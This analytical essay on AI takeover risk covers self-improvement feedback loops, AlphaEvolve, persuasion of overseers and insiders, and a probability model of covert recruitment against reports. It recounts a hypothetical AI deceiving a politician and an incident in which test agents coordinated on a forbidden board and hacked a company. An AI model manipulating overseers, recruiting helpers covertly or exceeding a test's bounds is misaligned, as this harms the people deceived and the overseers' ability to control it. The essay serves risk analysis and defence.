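Whether a language model needs a separate planner matters for takeover risk because building and connecting one would take extra work and give supervisors another component to watch or switch off. The best language models no longer need one for planning problems with clear rules. For strategy against people who resist, nobody has shown that language models can do without a planner, or that adding one would help much. Planners still use far less computation and are more dependable on the problems that suit them, and a language model with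 access to tools can run one when it needs to.

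## Intelligence amplification: whether language models still need another kind of AI

Baum thought language models might also need another kind of AI's help with intelligence amplification, in which an AI system raises its own cognitive capability. In 2024, people still did nearly all of the leading research on new models. By 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported that the company's models had made them several times as productive. How much this gain matters depends on whether each improvement in the models makes the next one easier, and on what the models still get from people and other software.

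### Four ways to raise capability

| Route | What changes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | Developers can train a larger model, or let it reason for longer | Chips, electricity and money |
| More copies | Many instances of the same model work at once | Computing power to run them, and work that can be divided |
| Better training data | The next model learns from better examples | A way to tell good examples from bad ones |
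| Better algorithms | The same computing power produces a more capable model | New ideas, and experiments to test them |

The first two routes don't require scientific discovery. A company that earns more from a better model can buy more chips for the next one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as self-evident that this is already happening at individual firms. An AI system acting against its developer's wishes would have to steal the computing power, earn it, or talk someone into providing it.

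Running more copies of a language model adds labour, but each copy is no cleverer than the original, so a thousand copies can run a thousand experiments and all overlook the same idea. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Estimates they cite imply that one extra point on the index is worth about as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Those estimates are out of date and only a rough guide.

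*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that self-improvement could involve AI agents, human researchers, automatic evaluators and computing infrastructure working together, rather than the single program rewriting its own code that people often picture. A company that uses its models to help build their successors might meet that description, but AI doing a growing share of the work does not prove that the process can sustain itself.

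### When each improvement helps with the next

Cunningham and colleagues ask how many points of capability, r, each extra point in one generation of models adds to the next, if the researchers and computers stay the same.

If r is 0.6, an initial gain of 10 points leads to another 6, then 3.6, then about 2.2, and the total approaches a limit of 25 points. If r is 1.2, the first five gains are 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 points, about 74 in total, and they keep growing. The dividing line is r = 1, where each gain leads to another of the same size. AI could therefore more than double the benefit of each human discovery, as it does when r is 0.6, without starting a runaway process.

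This simple model follows the consequences of one initial gain. In the fuller model, where researchers keep working, progress below the dividing line slows but does not stop.

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that if a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

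The value of r can also change over time. Suppose training a model involves two steps of 50 hours each, and AI learns to speed up only the first. Making that step ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, but even an infinitely fast first step would leave 50. Progress would be rapid at first and then stall, unless AI also began to improve the second step.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for the delay before an improvement makes research more productive. With r at 1.2, people would have five years to notice the 74-point gain and respond if each round took a year, but five weeks if each took a week. A rapid takeover would therefore need short rounds as well as a high r, but training and testing a large new model takes time.

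### Self-training and the need for a reliable score

The evidence available to Baum in 2024 mostly concerned better training data. In a 2022 study, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues had a language model answer existing sets of questions several times each, including word problems in mathematics and science. They then trained the model on the answers that most of its attempts agreed on. It improved without anyone telling it which answers were right. But if a model makes the same mistake every time, this method will reinforce the mistake.

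Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai used a better filter in their study, also from 2022, in which language models wrote a million programming puzzles with solutions. The researchers could run each solution to check whether it worked, and discard the failures before training. This check does not show whether a puzzle is worth solving, however, so a model could fill its training data with correct answers to trivial problems.

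AlphaZero inspired the puzzle study. This Google DeepMind program learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead and choose a better move. Training then brought the network's suggestions closer to the moves the search had chosen, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network made the next search stronger, and repeating this process eventually produced superhuman play.

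AlphaZero could improve this far because the rules of the game determine who has won. This result is as reliable for two superhuman players as for two beginners, so the program could keep learning after it had surpassed every person who might have judged its play. Haluptzok and colleagues speculated that superhuman programming might need similar self-play.

Most research has no equivalent score. A model trained to produce ideas that it rates highly may learn only to raise its own ratings, without producing better ideas. Persuasion is somewhere in between. The reward model that helped language models choose more persuasive replies provided an automatic score of a sort, but building it required a great many conversations with real people, and nobody knows how well it would work on arguments far stronger than those it was trained on.

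Baum also raised the possibility that models trained on text written by other models would drift away from human language and become worse at social manipulation. This way of amplifying intelligence could then weaken the ability that language models were supposed to contribute to a takeover. The models might also drift away from human values.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, another system from Google DeepMind, applies a language model and an automatic score to real research problems. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

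1. People write a starting program, which can be crude, and an evaluation function that gives any candidate program one or more scores.
2. Ordinary software picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt, along with their scores.
3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it. It can begin with easy tests, so that bad candidates do not waste much computing time.
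5. The new program goes into the database. An evolutionary procedure decides which programs to use in later prompts, favouring high scores but keeping some variety, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that becomes useful later. The loop then returns to step 2.

One problem was to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with as few individual multiplications as possible. The method taught in schools takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Using fewer multiplications matters because large matrices can be split into blocks and the method applied repeatedly. Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent.

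The language model mainly proposes changes. It can also suggest improvements to its own instructions and grade qualities, such as simplicity, that are hard to express in code. The evaluator, the database and the selection procedure are separate software.

AlphaEvolve arguably supports part (c) of Baum's conjecture, since evolutionary search is an older AI method, but its selection procedure contains no mathematical knowledge and only decides which programs the language model is given next. The results also depend on the language model. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve worked better with better models, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, gained nothing from larger ones.

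AlphaEvolve also did better than AlphaTensor, a more specialised AI that Google DeepMind had built earlier. AlphaTensor used reinforcement learning to look for faster ways of multiplying matrices. For 4 × 4 matrices, it found an improvement only in binary arithmetic, according to *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the newer system.

People still contribute a great deal to AlphaEvolve's work. The user typically provides the evaluator, which scores the programs, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Google DeepMind says that most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. If the score leaves out something important, the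 search will move towards programs that exploit the omission. AlphaEvolve cannot handle tasks that need experiments by hand.

Google has also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of its Gemini models, including the ones that AlphaEvolve runs on. AlphaEvolve made one frequently used piece of code 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the code originally took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so speeding it up further could not save much more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

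Here a language model did help to improve language models, but the gains were small. AlphaEvolve has since become a regular part of Google's infrastructure. Google DeepMind (2026) reports using it to help design the company's next generation of AI chips, and says that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing computer memory, a job that had previously taken people months.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

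Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the lines of code each engineer merged into the company's shared codebase per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This increase could greatly overstate the gain in useful work, since a model may write 200 lines where a person would write 50.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a more relevant finding from the same publication, that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. The figure was 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

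Anthropic and OpenAI also publish system cards, which describe what a new model can do and what risks it poses. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent system cards give mixed results on AI research. The models generally did better than people on optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but they solved few complex debugging problems. Benchmark questions also differ from the problems that arise in training a real language model.

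OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that its researchers find the models worth using. But the increase is hard to interpret without the starting share, since a rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would be 100-fold.

These are all companies' reports about themselves, and none directly measures how much faster AI is improving. Even a model that took over a large share of the research might not speed it up much. If the model did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only about 1.33 times as fast. In practice, a model would also help with the work that people still led, but its own work would take time and need checking.

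In open-ended research, part of the task is deciding what would count as a good answer. Cunningham and colleagues cite two relevant studies. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, found that AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's ideas. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in taste in choosing ideas and in carrying them out. Four attempts are too few to establish how often such weaknesses matter, but a high rating for an idea does not show that a model could complete the research.

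### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues used the available data to estimate whether AI progress has reached the point where it could accelerate without more people or computing power. They multiplied three quantities:

- how much research effort increases when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- how much algorithmic efficiency increases with more research effort. They assume that a 1 per cent rise in effort brings a 1 per cent rise in efficiency, because both had been roughly tripling every year
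- how much capability increases with more efficiency, which they put at about 0.065 points for each 1 per cent

On these figures, each additional point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent to make a further point possible, which corresponds to the dividing line at r = 1 in the simple model above.

The first quantity is the hardest to measure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the index, and Anthropic's staff estimated in a 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which makes r roughly 0.6. For r to reach the dividing line, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same period.

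Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Researchers' time is also only one input to research, so doubling what they can do does not double the output. The paper concludes that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

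An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent per point, but each of the last four would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

The result also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The calculation uses an estimate that efficiency triples each year, but other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If efficiency had grown tenfold while research effort tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and a true fourfold gain in productivity would already exceed it. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is far away.

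A shortage of computing power might hold back progress even if AI produced plenty of ideas. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If each new idea needs a large experiment, more AI researchers would mostly add to the number of experiments waiting to be run. Many past improvements in algorithms have worked best in very large training runs. If that continues, a system confined to its existing chips would eventually run out of improvements it could use.

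Forecasts vary widely. In a 2025 METR study, forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predictions, said 8 per cent. In May 2026, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. The two forecasts concern different events, and even a system that could build its successor might not start an acceleration.

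### What language models still lack

When solutions to a problem can be scored reliably and automatically, language models do not seem to need another kind of AI to help improve AI. They need an evaluator and a way to choose which attempts to build on, and both can be ordinary software. As with planning, reinforcement learning contributed to the models' abilities by training the language model, not by adding a separate system.

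In open-ended research, by contrast, the main thing missing is a dependable way to judge whether a question is worth asking or a result is convincing. People currently provide most of that judgement. Another kind of AI might be able to provide it, but there is no obvious candidate. AlphaZero doesn't help because its method requires an existing score. A better language model might provide the judgement instead, and the comparison of research decisions is a sign of progress in that direction, though the comparison comes from the company that makes the model.

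Cunningham and colleagues describe a possibility that fits Baum's view better, in which AI research agents become very good at raising benchmark scores but fail to find the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. Progress would then speed up in areas such as programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and remain slow elsewhere. Strategizing and social manipulation would probably be among the slower areas, since it can take months to find out whether a plan or a relationship has worked. Faster progress in those areas might require a new kind of AI, although language models could help to invent it.

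On current evidence, language models more clearly need better evaluators, more computing power and human direction than another kind of AI. This is less reassuring than if an essential technology were missing, because AI companies are already buying more computing power and building better evaluators for commercial reasons. They also have a strong incentive to reduce human direction as soon as their models can manage without it.

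## How influence over people could contribute to a takeover

An AI system that changes someone's mind gains power only if that person then acts, perhaps by approving a new use of the system, sharing a password, doing a paid job or voting for a law. Some of these acts take a minute, and others need the support of millions of people for years. The experiments on persuasion and deception are therefore much more relevant to some ways of gaining power than to others.

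### Whose decisions would have to change

| People influenced | Decision that has to change | How long the change must last | What else the AI would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers and developers | To trust the system, widen its access or dismiss a warning | Until the access is hard to withdraw, perhaps months | Useful work, and goals that training and testing do not reveal |
| Insiders with access | To share a credential, approve a payment or run a program | Minutes to days | Knowledge of who has access, and the skill to use it before someone cuts it off |
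| Hired or recruited helpers | To take on a task | As long as the task lasts | Money, a believable identity and a way to check the work |
| Publics and governments | To give AI systems powerful roles, or to leave them unrestricted | Years | A large audience, real usefulness and probably human allies |

Overseers already talk to the system every day. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, compares this kind of influence to that of an adviser who is nearly always right. It argues that people are wrong to picture a salesman, whom anyone can distrust.

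Its main example is a politician who once ignored an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI tells him that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining him. Over the next month he hears that the adviser has often been absent, reads a think-tank report critical of the adviser's record, and receives a flood of emails from constituents. The AI has shaped or invented much of this. When he asks for arguments against the accusation, it gives him the weakest ones. He has no particular reason to check this claim more than others, since the AI has often surprised him before and usually been right.

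The essay predicts that most people would accept a "slightly crazy" claim from an AI, though not necessarily any claim, and says a takeover probably would not require more than that. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who has seen a model correctly review a thousand changes to a program may accept its word on the next one. To exploit that trust, the model would need a hidden goal that survived further training. It would also have to behave well for a long time and then recognise when a false assurance was worth the risk.

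Persuasion fades, but this hardly matters when an insider has to make only one mistake. A stolen password may open a server, but the company can cancel the password. The system also needs the technical skill to use that access, and somewhere to run if its developer shuts it down. Influence over an insider is therefore most dangerous when the system is already good at hacking.

Helpers may not need any persuading beyond a wage. Baum notes that people could contribute to an AI system's research without realising it. A technician who assembles equipment for what she takes to be an ordinary company might know exactly what the job is and be wrong only about who the customer is. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, puts recruiting human help under "unauthorized resource acquisition",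 together with gaining extra permissions on a computer, and treats manipulation as a separate indicator. The separation makes sense because a system with money can buy a great deal of help honestly. It would have to earn or steal the money first, though, and helpers who learned whom they were working for might stop.

Public acceptance is different again because people can withdraw it. If a government puts AI systems in charge of a power grid, the next elected government can reverse that decision, at least while it still has staff who know how to run the grid. Support would have to last until the policy became very hard to reverse. Usefulness would probably sustain that support better than argument would, and so might emotional attachment, like that of the users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tens of millions of people use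 AI companion services. A company facing regulation could have its companions claim to be afraid of being altered or shut down. The company would be doing this for profit, but it would also make people less willing to switch AI systems off.

### Slow damage to collective judgement

Even if no system is trying to take over, persuasive AI could also raise the risk of a takeover by making people worse at working out what is true and agreeing on what to do.

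Training a system to convince people is easier than training it to explain things correctly. A developer can find out whether an answer was convincing by asking the people who read it, but checking whether it was correct requires someone who knows the subject, and many moral and political questions have no agreed answer to check against. This helps explain why training on users' approval can produce flattery even when no one at the company wants it.

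Political and religious movements could use the same technology on purpose. Movements that recruit hard and keep their members already tend to grow, but only up to a point, because enthusiasm wanes, messages change as people pass them on, and children disagree with their parents. An AI tutor or companion that taught one doctrine for years might remove some of these limits. Rival movements would then have more reason to keep their own members away from outside AI systems, for fear of manipulation. Communities might no longer share enough facts to argue with one another, or a country might end up with a government that almost nobody inside it can challenge. Either outcome would make it harder for the country to notice that AI systems were gaining too much power, or to cooperate with other countries in limiting it.

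The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that research on manipulation has shifted from misleading content spread at scale towards subtler forms such as sycophancy and emotional exploitation. It connects this shift to growth in use, with ChatGPT going from 200 million to 700 million weekly users within a year.

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, doubts that persuasive AI will decide elections. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he argues that careless use of AI by governments, politicians and the news media could instead harm democracy by eroding trust in all of them. People who think politicians are using AI to meddle in elections might stop believing that elections are fair, even if such meddling is rare. If he is right, exaggerated warnings about AI persuasion could add to this distrust.

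Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also expect a gradual process to be more likely than a sudden one. They distinguish losing control *of* AI, when a system gets past its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, when people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. They compare the gradual process to what happened in the Soviet Union. Many people at first supported the Bolsheviks' promises of peace and land, gave up property and free speech step by step, and ended up with a system that its leaders ran mainly to keep it in place. The example shows that people can lose control of something they built, but the Soviet state also relied on prisons and secret police, so it is a poor guide to how far persuasion alone could go.

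There is little direct evidence for this slow route. The measured effects of social media were mostly small, and much smaller than people had feared, and the same may prove true of chatbots. The timing is also uncertain, because slow damage requires years in which AI systems can influence people effectively but cannot yet take control more directly. One reason to expect such a period is that training can reward persuasion within minutes or days, whereas a plan that takes years gives feedback only at the end. Events so far fit this expectation. By 2026 language models could out-argue champion debaters in writing, but nobody had shown that they could carry out a long strategy against determined opponents. If their planning keeps improving quickly, however, the period could be short.

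### How far recruitment could go before someone reports it

An AI system that needs secret help risks exposure each time it approaches a person, because that person might tell someone else. A simple model shows how much this risk matters.

Suppose the system approaches people one at a time. Each approach succeeds with probability p, leads to a report with probability q, and otherwise has no effect. The first report ends the attempt. The chance of getting one recruit before any report is the chance of succeeding at once, plus the chance of one approach without effect followed by a success, and so on:

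p + (1 − p − q)p + (1 − p − q)²p + … = p / (p + q)

If the approaches are independent, the chance of getting k recruits before the first report is

(p / (p + q))<sup>k</sup>

With p = 2 per cent and q = 10 per cent, this is about 17 per cent for one recruit and 0.5 per cent for three. The values of p and q are invented, because nobody has measured how often people would agree to, or report, a serious request of this kind. The table shows the results for other values.

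| Chance of success (p) | Chance of a report (q) | One recruit | Three recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 4% | 10% | 29% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 5% | 29% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 1% | 67% | 30% |

Only the ratio of p to q affects the result. A system would gain as much from becoming twice as persuasive as from becoming half as likely to provoke a report. Getting people to report odd requests is therefore as useful a defence as making them harder to persuade, and probably easier.

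The formula does not include the number of people the system can talk to. The ability to hold a million conversations is one of a language model's main advantages in persuading the public, but when a single report is enough to end the attempt, each additional person the system approaches is another chance for it to be caught.

The model assumes that someone acts on a report before the next approach. If the system instead approached 100 people at once, an average of two would agree and ten would report it, and the chance of at least three recruits would be about 32 per cent. The reports would come too late to prevent the recruitment. Whether this helped the system would depend on how quickly its developer responded and whether the recruits could do anything useful before then.

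The other large assumption, that people respond independently, could also be false. Colleagues talk to one another, so someone who ignored a strange message might report it after hearing that a friend had received one too. That would make recruitment harder than the formula suggests. A recruit might also vouch for the system to other people, which would make recruitment easier.

A less obvious failure comes from not knowing p and q. Suppose that half of all organisations have a strong habit of reporting, with q = 19 per cent, and half have a weak one, with q = 1 per cent. The average q is still 10 per cent. The chance of three recruits would be under 0.1 per cent in the first kind and about 30 per cent in the second. A system in an organisation picked at random would therefore have about a 15 per cent chance, some thirty times what the simple formula gives using the average q. Nearly all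 the risk would come from the organisations with a weak habit of reporting.

If each attempt had a 0.5 per cent chance of getting three recruits, about 150 separate attempts would give an even chance that at least one succeeded, provided nobody learned from the failures. But recruits can change their minds. If each of the three had a 20 per cent chance of confessing before the work was done, the chance of success would fall by about half.

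The model applies best to insiders and to helpers who know that something is wrong. It is of little use for a technician who believes she has an ordinary job, because she has nothing to report. It also fits the trusted adviser poorly, because the politician in the essay would not report his AI for warning him about a colleague. In that case, q might be close to zero even if the warning was false.

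### Reach, checks and competition

Simon's main objection, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), is that getting someone's attention is difficult, whereas persuasiveness is the "easy" part. The experiments avoid this difficulty by recruiting participants, a limitation that the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges in its own research in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

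Zhongren Chen and colleagues, whom Simon cites, estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Since the conversation costs almost nothing, most of the expense must come from finding people and getting them to talk. At these prices, changing a million votes would cost at least $48 million, which a rich campaign could afford but a system without money could not.

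Elections so far also support the objection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, which Simon wrote with Sacha Altay in 2025, argues that other factors, including politicians' own willingness to lie, largely overshadowed AI's influence on recent national elections. People were also hard to reach because so much else competed for their attention. Elections held before 2025 are weak evidence of what later models could do, but better arguments would not have made people easier to reach.

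The objection is much weaker for routes that depend on a few people who already use AI at work. An engineer who asks a model to check her code has already given it her attention, and so has an official who asks it to summarize a bill. *Powerful misaligned AIs* notes that the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Such access means that a system with a hidden goal would not have to compete with television and social media for officials' attention, though it does not show that officials believe whatever the systems tell them.

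Identity checks would stop some attempts by an AI system to pass as someone else. Calling the real executive back exposes a cloned voice, and an employer who insists on meeting contractors will not hire a language model by mistake. But these checks do nothing when people trust an assistant they know is an AI, and they offer limited protection once a real person is acting on the system's behalf.

Competing sources of persuasion are a more general defence. People hear from friends, newspapers, opponents and, increasingly, other AI systems. Simon expects them to find reasons to discount what they dislike from a language model, as they already do with politicians. In the conspiracy-theory experiments, an immediate rebuttal more than undid the effect of false claims. If several competing models were available, one might expose another's false claims.

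*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* doubts that other AIs would reliably expose an AI's manipulation. A person's own AI may decide which articles and messages they see, and can summarise an opponent's case badly. A second AI might share the first one's aims, or never see the lie. Even if the two AIs argued openly, the person might give up on finding the truth, pick a favourite, or put the disagreement down to the kind of mistake AIs often make. People who responded by distrusting all AIs would work more slowly and might lose out to people who kept trusting them.

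These are plausible difficulties, but the essay deliberately assumes almost the worst about AI systems, including that developers cannot easily train hidden goals away and that different models will cooperate against people. It supports its pessimism about correction with examples such as tobacco executives who kept insisting that smoking was safe. The executives had a large financial stake in that belief, so the example is better evidence of how people resist an unwelcome truth than of how they treat a trusted source that turns out to be wrong. Liu and colleagues' quiz is evidence against this pessimism, since people became less willing to follow Claude after it had argued against an answer they were sure of.

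Institutions often require several people to approve important decisions. This gives some protection against manipulation, but much less if a system can approach each person repeatedly. Suppose three officials must approve a decision and each has a 2 per cent chance of giving way when approached. If the system can approach each of them only once, the chance that all three agree is 0.02³, or eight in a million. If it can keep trying until each one agrees or reports it, the chance rises to 0.5 per cent, as in the recruitment model.

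The protection also depends on the officials judging independently. If all three rely on the same assistant to summarise the file, one misleading summary could sway them all, and three approvals would offer little more safety than one. For this reason, the essay recommends that governments avoid large shared memories that would let copies of an AI coordinate, and place AIs with conflicting goals where they can check each other. An institution could also have at least one approver read the original documents without an assistant, though this would take longer.

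Finally, the effects of persuasion fade. This is a serious obstacle to changing public opinion, but it hardly matters for obtaining a password. An assistant that speaks to someone every working day might be able to renew the effect, though daily contact would also give people more opportunities to notice the manipulation.

Together, the objections count most against a takeover that begins with mass persuasion, and least against one that begins with a few people who trust a useful system. But almost all the good evidence on persuasion comes from single conversations about politics between strangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls for research under more realistic conditions.

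### Whether manipulation still stands out

Social manipulation was one of the two capabilities Baum rated highest in 2024. He described what was missing for the others, so his standards can be compared with later events.

Baum's concern about hacking was with systems that could carry out cyber operations on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack after exchanging messages on a board they were not supposed to have. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, so the attack was not an attempt to gain lasting power. But it went well beyond what Baum had seen in 2024, and it affected a real company, whereas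 most evidence of manipulation comes from volunteers and simulations.

The delay is also relevant to the recruitment model's assumption that a warning leads to a quick response. In this case, the victim knew about the break-in before the developer knew who had done it.

AI systems have also improved at technology research, though less clearly by Baum's standard, which was whether they could lead the work themselves. AlphaEvolve has produced new results, but people still choose its problems and usually decide how to score its answers.

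The evidence on economic productivity also mostly concerns AI helping people work, as in the surveys of Anthropic's staff and other technical workers. An AI system acting for itself would need to earn and keep money without a human employer. To operate without people, it would also have to run the physical economy. Productivity gains in office work are weak evidence that AI could do either.

Manipulation is therefore no longer clearly the strongest capability on Baum's list. Hacking at least rivals it, and planning has improved a great deal. A system that can break into a server has less need to persuade an employee to open it, and a group of agents can do for itself any task that needs only a computer. But hacking is a poor substitute for manipulation where a decision legally or practically belongs to people. A system cannot make a parliament pass a law, or make voters content with it, by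 breaking into computers. Even a system that had seized a data centre would need people to keep supplying electricity and spare parts.

Persuasion and hacking also make each other more effective. Information stolen from an email account can make a false message much more convincing, and a trusted employee whom the model has manipulated can explain away an alarm set off by a break-in. An evaluator who tested the two abilities separately and found each just short of dangerous would miss the risk of combining them.

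### Thresholds for dangerous manipulation

AI developers and regulators have reached different conclusions about whether manipulation deserves the same kind of monitoring as hacking or biological weapons.

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. The highest risk level for persuasion was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. The revised framework tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as investigating misuse and prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning.

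There is a reasonable case for this. A persuasive model seldom causes a catastrophe by itself, its effects are hard to measure outside a laboratory, and rules on use can deal with many of the likely harms. But the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is poorly suited to slow damage to public judgement, because it would be late to start tracking such damage once it had become irremediable. Rules on use are also aimed at customers, so they do not apply to a model that manipulates its own developers.

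Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The company said the addition builds on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. It called the threshold exploratory, which seems fair because later experiments by Akbulut and colleagues could not cleanly separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. This threshold, too, is mainly about people misusing a model, and the framework deals with a model's own hidden aims separately.

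The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, along with loss of control, cyber attacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Its description covers manipulation of large populations and of high-stakes decision-makers, the small groups of people who matter most in a rapid takeover. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them were due to start a year later.

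The disagreement is partly about what a threshold is for. OpenAI's choice to leave out persuasion makes sense if thresholds are meant to identify capabilities that could cause a disaster alone, but it omits useful information if they are meant to show when several capabilities are becoming dangerous in combination.

### Warning signs

The second purpose is closer to Baum's. He advised monitoring language models for increases in the capabilities that takeover might need, and for attempts to acquire power. He argued that this information is valuable even if the risk is low, because a takeover would probably be irreversible and measures against it have to be taken beforehand. If monitoring found such signs, governments and companies might halt development until they had dealt with the danger. If it found none, he thought more aggressive measures might be unjustified. He was wary of proposals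 such as a global ban enforced by air strikes, which could start a war between nuclear powers.

By that standard, several signs have changed since 2024, as language models have improved markedly at persuasion, planning and hacking. Baum did not say how much change would justify a halt, so his advice does not settle how anyone should respond. A threshold set in advance is one way to fill that gap, because it commits a developer to a response before there is money to lose by responding.

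Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale for the whole problem, based on how intelligence agencies track threats. The seven kinds of behaviour they watch for in a model are manipulation, unauthorised resource acquisition, scheming, deception, self-preservation, pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, and gradual drift in behaviour after release.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
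| 0 | No signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same behaviour |
| 3 | A consistent pattern of incidents across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, with several signs together, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls that no longer work, with harm on a large scale |

They report that all seven behaviours have already appeared, some of them in products that people use. If so, Level 1 no longer describes the situation. The scale is a sensible way to give engineers and officials a shared vocabulary, but incident counts include only what somebody noticed, so a clumsy system that alarmed many users could score higher than a skilful one that had quietly won its supervisors' trust.

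In the recruitment model, each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of being reported, so continued attempts would produce about five reports for every recruit. AI companies could easily keep a shared record of cases in which a system pressed someone for access, money or secrecy, including cases where the person refused. A rise in these reports could reveal recruitment attempts well before any succeeded.

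Reports would not reveal a trusted AI adviser that was wrong on purpose, because its advice would look the same as usual. To detect this, a supervisor would have to mix questions with known answers into the system's ordinary work and check whether its errors tend to favour its own access or survival. Even this could miss a system that recognised the test questions, or one that waited to lie until it was asked a question nobody could check.
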